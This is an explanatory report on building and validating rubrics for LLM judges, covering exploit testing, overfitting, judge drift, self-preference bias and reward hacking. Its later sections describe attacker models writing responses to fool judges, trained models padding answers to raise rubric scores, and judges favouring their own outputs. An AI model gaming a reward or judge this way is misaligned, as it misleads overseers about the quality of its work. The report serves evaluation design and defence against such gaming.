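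Judges did about as well without a rubric in tests by Roy and colleagues, who tried three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of these six combinations, the judge often failed to give a readable answer when it had no rubric. Across the other five, average accuracy was 68.7% without a rubric, 68.7% with Auto-Rubric and 68.5% with PReMISE after preference repair. On UltraFeedback, fewer than one of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied to a typical prompt, so judges using it may have been working almost without a rubric.

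The preference repair therefore mostly undid the harm from the discovered criteria. The rubric is still useful because people can read it to see what the judge is supposed to reward. But a team that compared only the versions before and after repair would think it had gained 3.6 points over doing nothing.

Rubrics can help much more in a narrower setting. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a rubric for comparing sets of search results on 2,000 pairs that people had judged. The rubric raised the judge's match with people from 68.7% to 79.3%. Removing the negative criteria lowered the match by 6.5 points, and removing the finer subcriteria lowered it by 5.0. A judge may already reflect what people like in a chatbot's answer, but it may need a rubric to apply the weight a particular search service puts on fresh or authoritative results, or to apply a shop's returns policy.

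Roy and colleagues also say PReMISE isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits and firm policies. So the shop could use it for tone but not for "correct policy".

### The exploit test

To measure the exploit rate, Roy and colleagues have an attacker model read a criterion and write 500 responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. For the criterion about evidence, it might fill a response with citations and technical vocabulary that don't support the claims. A judge scores each response from 0 to 10. A separate verifier model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether the high-scoring responses are genuine or exploits. The exploit rate, which they call the Verified Fool Rate, is the share of responses that score at least 7 and that the verifier labels as exploits.

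Three people checked the verifier on 42 responses. By majority vote, they confirmed 16 of the 22 exploits it had flagged (72.7%) and found three it had missed. The rates in the table are therefore rough. Comparisons between rubrics are more reliable, but only if the verifier makes similar errors on each.

Precise criteria can be easier to exploit than general ones. PReMISE's discovered rubrics had an exploit rate of 46.4%, compared with 33.0% for AgentEval's more general ones. Roy and colleagues attribute this to precise wording, which gives the attacker a clear target. They say Auto-Rubric's rate was low partly because its criteria apply too rarely to attack.

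In PReMISE's second repair, a model studies cases that the judge got wrong and edits the criterion. It can use only seven kinds of edit, such as saying when the criterion doesn't apply, naming a superficial feature that earns no credit, or capping the score when a response contains a false claim. Leaving aside a similar limit on preference fit, the program accepts an edit if

exploits(r′) < exploits(r) and reliability(r′) ≥ reliability(r) − δ

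where δ is the loss of reliability that the user will tolerate. This is the floor method with a different aim in front. With δ = 0, the exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and α ended at 0.519. With no limit on the loss, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and α to 0.488. Accuracy stayed at about 65% in both cases, so making a rubric harder to exploit didn't make it better at predicting preferences.

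On the reported averages, α was 0.012 lower for the δ = 0 version than for the discovered rubric, and it fell on all four datasets, so the change is not the strict Pareto improvement that Roy and colleagues call it. The limit applied to the development data, and a rubric that meets it there can miss it on other outputs. Most teams would probably accept this small loss in exchange for ten points fewer exploits.

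The limit helped even less when the researchers ran the exploit repair after the preference repair. Averaged over the four datasets, the exploit rate was about 34% and α was 0.474 without the limit. Both were worse with it, at 38% and 0.468. If the shop needs an α of at least 0.6 in use, it should therefore require more than 0.6 on its development set.

When the exploit rate is added as a third measure, four rubrics are undominated: the earlier three and PReMISE after exploit repair without a floor. Adding measures tends to enlarge the frontier, because a rubric stays on it if it beats each other rubric on at least one measure. AgentEval had the highest agreement, so no other rubric could dominate it, although Roy and colleagues call PReMISE "the only undominated rubric" in a figure caption.

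### Selecting criteria for consistency alone

PReMISE uses human preferences to choose criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that selects criteria using only patterns in judges' scores, on 750 pairs of responses from RubricBench. For each request, a model proposed revisions to a rubric, and two judges applied them to six sample responses of varying quality. The program looked for scores that differed between responses (discrimination) and were similar between the two judges for the same response (stability). It also applied small penalties for overlapping or additional criteria.

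Of the revisions chosen this way, 17.84% failed a check on their meaning, for example because they didn't fit the task. The researchers then removed invalid revisions before the program made its choice. They also tried simply telling the model to write valid, discriminating and stable criteria.

| Method | Discrimination | Variance between judges | Invalid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.511 | 0.275 | Not applicable | 48.1% |
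| Instructions only | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Selection by scores only | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| Check on meaning, then selection by scores | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

Checking meaning first lost some discrimination and stability but produced the highest average accuracy. Its lead was less than one point, or about seven pairs, and one of the two judges did slightly better with instructions alone. The combined method's 0% invalid rate is expected, because the check removes anything that would count as invalid.

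Stronger evidence comes from the full method, ARTS-Hybrid, which builds a separate rubric for each request. It starts with broad criteria and splits them into narrower ones. Among the possible splits that pass the check on meaning, it picks the one with the highest value of

0.25 × discrimination + 0.30 × agreement + 0.45 × stability − penalty for overlap

In this formula, "agreement" means the judges give the same response similar scores, and "stability" means they spread their scores to a similar extent. The method combines a weighted sum with a hard requirement. No term compares the scores with human judgements, so only the check on meaning keeps the criteria tied to the task.

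Without that check, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 14.0 points on all four benchmarks tested. Without selection by scores, accuracy fell on three of them by 0.6 to 6.2 points and rose by 0.5 on the fourth. The full method beat judging without a rubric on all six benchmarks, by 1 to 10 points. PReMISE's general rubrics did not beat judging without a rubric on average, perhaps because they can't specify what a particular request needs.

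### Trees and weights

Qian and colleagues also tested whether arranging criteria in a tree helps. They asked a model either to write a flat list or to start with broad headings and split them. According to one judge, the tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and a single flat list covered 52.2%, but repeated flat lists averaged 56.8%, so the tree's advantage over them was small. Combining those lists might have removed it, since different lists may contain different criteria. According to a second judge, the tree covered 43.9% and the repeated lists 41.1%.

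The tree was more useful for giving judges context. The researchers edited good responses to violate particular criteria, then asked judges to identify exactly which ones. Showing each criterion with the headings above it raised accuracy in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Having the judge first pick the branches that looked suspicious lowered accuracy in all six, by up to 7.5 points, because a judge that skipped a branch missed every violation in it. The shop can group its criteria under headings, but the judge should still check every criterion.

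Changing the weights made little difference. Qian and colleagues combined the same marks in four ways, including the formula from *Recursive Rubric Decomposition* that reduces the weight of overlapping criteria. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with the other. In *From Relevance to Utility*, switching to equal weights lowered performance by 0.3 points.

The result may depend on the task, since the scoring formula mattered much more in DRBench Pro. These comparisons also don't show whether a false deadline should fail a reply outright. But the shop would probably gain more from a day spent on the wording of its criteria than from a day spent on the exact weights.

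### When both aims can still improve

A first-draft rubric is rarely on the frontier, so revising it can usually improve both alignment and agreement. PReMISE's preference repair raised accuracy and lowered α on average, but the results varied by dataset. On UltraFeedback, accuracy rose by about 11 points and α went from 0.469 to 0.471. On the other three datasets, where accuracy rose by only about 1.4 points on average, α fell by 0.036 to 0.059.

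Zhang, Gao and colleagues also improved both alignment and agreement, on average, by deriving clearer instructions from human-scored outputs. Edits to the shop's rubric should do the same when they supply a missing order date, split a criterion that combines two questions, or define an ambiguous word using the panel's answer. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that there is more room for such gains on criteria a rater can check than on matters of taste.

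A single rubric edit that raises agreement among raters but lowers alignment with stakeholders doesn't prove that the two aims conflict, because a different edit might raise both. A conflict is more likely if raters have all the relevant facts and several different edits have each improved one aim and worsened the other by more than the margin of error.

### Choosing a rubric for a particular use

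If a choice remains, staff can make it in four steps:

1. Have the same judges score the same development replies under every version, including the current rubric and no rubric at all. Measure alignment with the panel and agreement among the judges.
2. Ask the panel to strike out any criterion it wouldn't defend, however consistently judges apply it.
3. Drop a version if another is at least as good on both aims and better on one by more than the margin of error.
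4. Set a floor that suits the use and pick the version that is best on the main aim. If the leaders are too close to separate, take the one that is better on the other aim.

**Monitoring a product.** The shop mainly wants to know whether its replies are getting better or worse. A weekly average over 1,000 replies cancels most random errors, so agreement on single replies can be fairly low. Averaging does not cancel the effect of a change in the judge, however. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a newer version of Mistral-Small replaced the old one as the judge of a set of proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top selection changed.

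The floor should therefore apply to the judge's agreement with its own earlier marks on a fixed set of replies. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends such a set, with human labels that never change, because the judge's scores on it can change only if the judge does. Once the judge meets that floor, staff should maximise alignment, giving extra weight to catching false deadlines. If the judge also blocks individual replies, as Netflix's does, each random error affects somebody, so the shop also needs a floor for agreement on single replies.

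When the goal is to compare models, judges need to agree on the order of the models, not on every reply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare nine AI systems on 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. Rank correlations (τ) between the judges' rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89 even though its agreement with individual votes (κ) was only 0.30.

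The study varied the judge, not the rubric, but it shows that requiring agreement can remove wrong conclusions. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 comparisons between systems and matched the human result on only seven. When Han and Kim also required Claude Haiku 4.5 to reach the same conclusion, seven of the remaining eight conclusions were right, but 15 comparisons had no answer. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched people on 22 of the 23, and requiring them to agree changed nothing because they both made the same mistake on the other one.

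For this use, the shop should start with a few models that people have already compared. It can set a minimum level of agreement between different judges' rankings, then choose the rubric and judge whose ranking is closest to the human one. It should also report how many comparisons are inconclusive, because a strict minimum can make the results look accurate by leaving most comparisons undecided.

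**Supplying a training reward.** In training, a consistent fault in the scores does more harm than random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term instead of quality. High agreement offers little protection, because judges can share a bias. The first limit should therefore be a ceiling on the exploit rate, followed by the best available alignment. Agreement needs only a low floor, to keep noise from drowning out the differences between replies.

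In the PReMISE table, only AgentEval, Auto-Rubric, and the PReMISE version with exploit repair and no floor meet a 35% ceiling on exploit rate. Auto-Rubric's criteria apply too rarely to help much in judging most replies. Roy and colleagues suggest the PReMISE version when resistance to exploits matters most. AgentEval still looks like the better starting point because it has higher accuracy and agreement, and the three-point difference in exploit rate is small given the verifier's errors.

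None of those figures come from a training run, but Qian and colleagues did train a small model with their rubrics as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 38.9 with step-by-step reasoning and from 34.9 to 35.2 without it. The same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the results, so these small gains may partly reflect that judge's biases. If the shop trains its chatbot on its rubric, a different judge, and preferably the panel, should grade the results.

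## Testing a tuned rubric and keeping it valid

The version of the rubric that does best on the shop's development replies will usually do a little worse on new ones. Some of its lead comes from better wording and some from luck, and picking the highest-scoring version favours lucky ones. This is called overfitting. The 50 replies set aside as a test set can show how much of the gain is real, but only if staff use them carefully.

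### How much luck can add

Suppose an LLM judge matches the panel on 70% of n replies. The 95% interval around that figure is

±1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This comes to ±9 percentage points with 100 replies and ±1.6 with 3,000. With the shop's 50 test replies it is ±13.

Choosing among versions makes things worse. If 20 rubrics would all match the panel on 70% of the shop's mail, each result on 100 replies has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the winner would look about 8.6 points too good. In practice, the versions are tested on the same replies and make many of the same mistakes, so their results are correlated. If their sampling errors correlate at 0.8, the excess shrinks to 8.6 × √(1 − 0.8) = 3.8 points, which staff could still mistake for the effect of a good edit.

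### A fair test

Related outputs should stay on the same side of the split. The 400 news summaries in Han and Kim's experiment came from only 25 articles. If summaries of one article appear in both sets, an example added to the rubric during tuning can reveal what is wrong with a summary in the test set. Han and Kim therefore kept all summaries of an article in the same set. The shop should do the same with its replies to each customer.

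A test also provides less information when its outputs are related. With 16 summaries per article and a correlation of 0.2 between marks for summaries of the same article, 400 summaries provide as much information as 400 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 100 unrelated ones. Han and Kim allowed for this by resampling whole articles when they calculated their intervals.

Staff should use the test set only once. If they edit the rubric after seeing the result and then test again, the test replies have become development replies. Han and Kim extracted the human labels for their test outputs only after they had fixed the rubrics, the judges' settings and the statistical tests. The shop could have someone outside the team hold the panel's grades until the rubric's wording is final.

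Teams should test both versions of a rubric on the same replies. When staff told the judge to use the order date, its agreement with the panel rose from 80% to 86% on 50 replies. If each version had been tested on a different set of 50, the margin of error on the six-point gain would be about ±15 points. With the same replies, it is about ±10 if the edit changed only seven marks, bringing five into agreement with the panel and two out of agreement. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance. If the pattern continued, the shop would need about 150 replies before the interval for the gain excluded zero.

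Finally, the test needs a control edit, like Han and Kim's edits to randomly chosen clauses. The shop can rewrite a criterion that has caused no trouble and see how much that changes the scores.

### Can the judge replace people?

A good result on the test set still doesn't tell the shop whether it can stop paying people to mark replies. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for deciding:

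1. At least three people and the judge mark the same 50 to 100 outputs.
2. Leave out one person. For each output, check whether the judge or that person matches the others better. The better match gets a point, and a tie gives both a point.
3. Test whether the judge's share of points is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. If it clearly is, the judge beats that person.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
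5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The margin reflects the savings from using a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

Suppose the judge matches the rest of the panel better than the shop's manager on 8 of 100 replies, the manager does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.88 and the manager 0.92. With ε at 0.2, the judge still counts as beating the manager (p < 0.001), despite its slightly lower score. With ε at 0.1, it doesn't (p ≈ 0.09). In the original experiments, nearly every model passed nearly everywhere with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. The suggested values also give a judge the most leeway against experts, whose marks are usually the most reliable. That makes sense for saving money, but the shop should choose a small ε for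 "correct policy", where mistakes are expensive.

The test can also pass a poor judge when nearly all outputs deserve the same score. On one set of news summaries, people gave 89% of them top marks for consistency. Mistral 7B passed on consistency largely because it gave top marks about as often, even though its scores across four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight. The shop's staff should also check how many bad replies the judge catches.

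The procedure assumes that the human raters' collective view is a good proxy for the truth. Weak raters make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another. Like the reference panel, these raters should mark without the rubric.

The test also needs a record of who gave each label, and each person should mark at least 30 outputs. Many crowdsourced datasets don't meet these conditions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes the original test's three authors, removes both conditions. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the judge's label and compares α before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 − α) by at most 10%. For example, if α among people is 0.5, the test must show that α falls by less than 0.05.

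In simulations with 200 outputs, this version accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. That rose to 95 when each judge could use its best prompt, though some of the rise may be luck, since the judges had up to five tries on the same outputs. All the judges passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed it on persuasiveness, so the shop can't rely on a pass from someone else's task.

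Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people. They also advise against using it when human α is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random starts to pass when α falls below 0.1. A judge can pass with the whole panel and still disagree with a group within it. On conversations rated for safety, four judges passed with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

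### Choosing which replies people label

People's time usually limits the size of these tests. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which outputs people should label to estimate how closely a judge agrees with them. Several other LLMs first score every output. A program measures how closely the judge agrees with those models across all the outputs, then draws 20 random samples of outputs and picks the sample in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only that sample.

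The researchers tested this on 75 combinations of a judge and a rated quality, with 5 to 50 labels each time. Its estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the truth than those from random samples, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. But it beat a random sample in only 53.8% of individual trials, which suggests it mainly avoids very unrepresentative samples. With 50 labels, it lost to random sampling slightly more often than it won for two of the four statistics, α and the ICC.

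The method relies on the assumption that if a sample is typical of how the judge agrees with other models, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues found signs that this assumption fails on some of the data. It seems especially doubtful when all the models overlook the same invented deadlines. The shop could use Metric Match for a quick first look at a new judge, but its final test needs a random sample, because ordinary confidence intervals depend on random sampling.

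### Correcting a pass rate

Even a judge that passes these tests makes mistakes, and they distort the pass rate that the shop reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good replies that the judge rightly passes with bad ones that it wrongly passes:

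observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 70% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected pass rate is 0.5 / 0.7 = 71.4%. The two kinds of error almost cancel out here, but if 95% of the replies were good, the judge would pass only 86.5%.

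The shop knows the judge's error rates only from the replies that its panel has labelled, so the corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n replies, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. The panel has labelled m₀ bad replies and m₁ good ones. With 1,000 judged replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about ±7.9 points, compared with ±2.8 for the uncorrected rate. Judging a million replies would narrow it only to ±6.8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the panel's labels.

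The labelled set can contain unusually many bad replies, as the shop's does, because staff calculate sensitivity from the good replies alone and specificity from the bad ones alone. However, Lee and colleagues assume the judge's error rates depend only on whether a reply is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can go wrong when those rates also depend on which model wrote the reply.

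In one of Fiedler's tests, the judge Mistral Large marked biology answers from two models. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers: sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

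A method called PPI++ did better. It starts with the pass rate that people gave a model's labelled answers, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's pass rates on that model's unlabelled and labelled answers. It put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. So if the shop wants to compare two versions of its chatbot, the panel should label replies from both. If the judge is close to guessing on either, the shop shouldn't claim that one is better based on the judge's marks.

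### What can change after release

A rubric that passed every test can fail months later without being edited, for example if the provider replaces the judge model and the new model applies the same wording differently. Fiedler notes that the shop doesn't need new human labels in this case. It can recalculate the error rates by running the new judge on the replies the panel has already labelled, provided those replies still resemble the ones the chatbot writes.

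A smaller check can come first. Before their experiment, Han and Kim gave each judge ten made-up outputs for each dataset, five clearly good and five clearly bad. A judge failed if it scored a bad output above its good counterpart or gave too many unreadable answers. They replaced one Gemini model that failed, then discovered that the provider's batch service hadn't been enforcing the required answer format. A sudden change in scores can therefore come from the software around a judge.

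The shop may also switch its chatbot to a model from the same family as the judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own outputs even when the criteria leave no room for opinion. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged them against criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or whether code passed a test. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

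On the writing instructions, the differences were mostly small. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. That ratio means it wrongly passed at most 5% of the other models' failures, and its marks were 97% accurate overall. The bias could have arisen because strong models make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also compared cases of similar difficulty. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 7 to 15 times as often in three of four difficulty groups. Qwen 3 235B, by contrast, was slightly harder on its own code.

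On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. Both were compared with a majority vote of five LLM judges, which may have had biases of their own. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and so were criteria that penalise a fault. On the writing instructions, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Dropping criteria on which judges disagreed also helped. Pombal and colleagues' results are a good reason for the shop to choose a judge from a different model family than its chatbot.

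The mail changes when the shop starts selling furniture or shortens its return window. Stakeholders can also change their minds, as the research on criteria drift showed. Staff can tell these changes apart with both a fresh random sample every month and the fixed set of labelled replies they use for monitoring.

| What changed | Sign | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its software | Its marks on the fixed replies change | The judge on all labelled replies, then its error rates and any recalibration |
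| The chatbot now comes from the judge's family | The judge passes more of its bad replies than of other models' | The error rates for each chatbot, and a comparison with an unrelated judge |
| The replies or the policy | The judge matches the panel less often on fresh replies but not on the fixed ones | The panel on more fresh replies, then tuning and a new test |
| What stakeholders want | The panel gives hidden old replies different grades | The panel on the affected replies, then tuning and a new test |

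A monthly sample of 50 replies can reveal only a large fall in the judge's agreement with the panel. If the two normally agree on 86% of replies, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so staff should also pool samples from several months.

### When a model trains on the rubric

Developers change a model's outputs most deliberately when they train it on the rubric's scores. This risks reward hacking, where the score rises but quality doesn't. Reward hacking also happens with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model past a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

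In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical consultations with a reward that added up the rubric criteria it met. Its score for coverage rose by 5 points, but its score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting value, and it wrote four times as much. The usual rubric score improved, and the damage showed only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

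They also had two LLM judges compare answers without a rubric. Averaged over three training runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all of them. No patients or doctors made these comparisons, but LLM judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones is fairly convincing. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed in science, so the harm wasn't universal.

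A better judge only partly fixes the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes: a judge that credits criteria the answer doesn't meet, and a rubric that leaves something out. Strong judges scored the trained model above the original when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared answers without it. A model can meet every listed criterion and still become less precise, relevant or concise if no criterion covers those qualities. Stronger judging during training reduced the preference for the original model but didn't eliminate it.

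*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks during training whether the model is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family mark the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts. If the training judge passes a growing share of criteria that the stronger judge rejects, the model is learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes. To counter this, the method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and says the two approaches can work together. Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, so it seems unlikely to fix an incomplete rubric on its own.

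If the shop trained its chatbot on the returns rubric, the "next step" criterion would be an obvious one to exploit. The chatbot could learn to add warranty claims, the manufacturer's phone number and a list of repair shops to every refusal. PReMISE's exploit test might find this problem before training. During training, staff should track the length of replies and have the panel compare replies from the trained and original chatbots without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score keeps rising while the panel increasingly prefers the original, staff should stop training and read the replies that the panel rejected. If a stronger judge disagrees with the marks those replies received, the training judge is at fault. If it agrees, the rubric is probably missing a criterion, such as one against padding.
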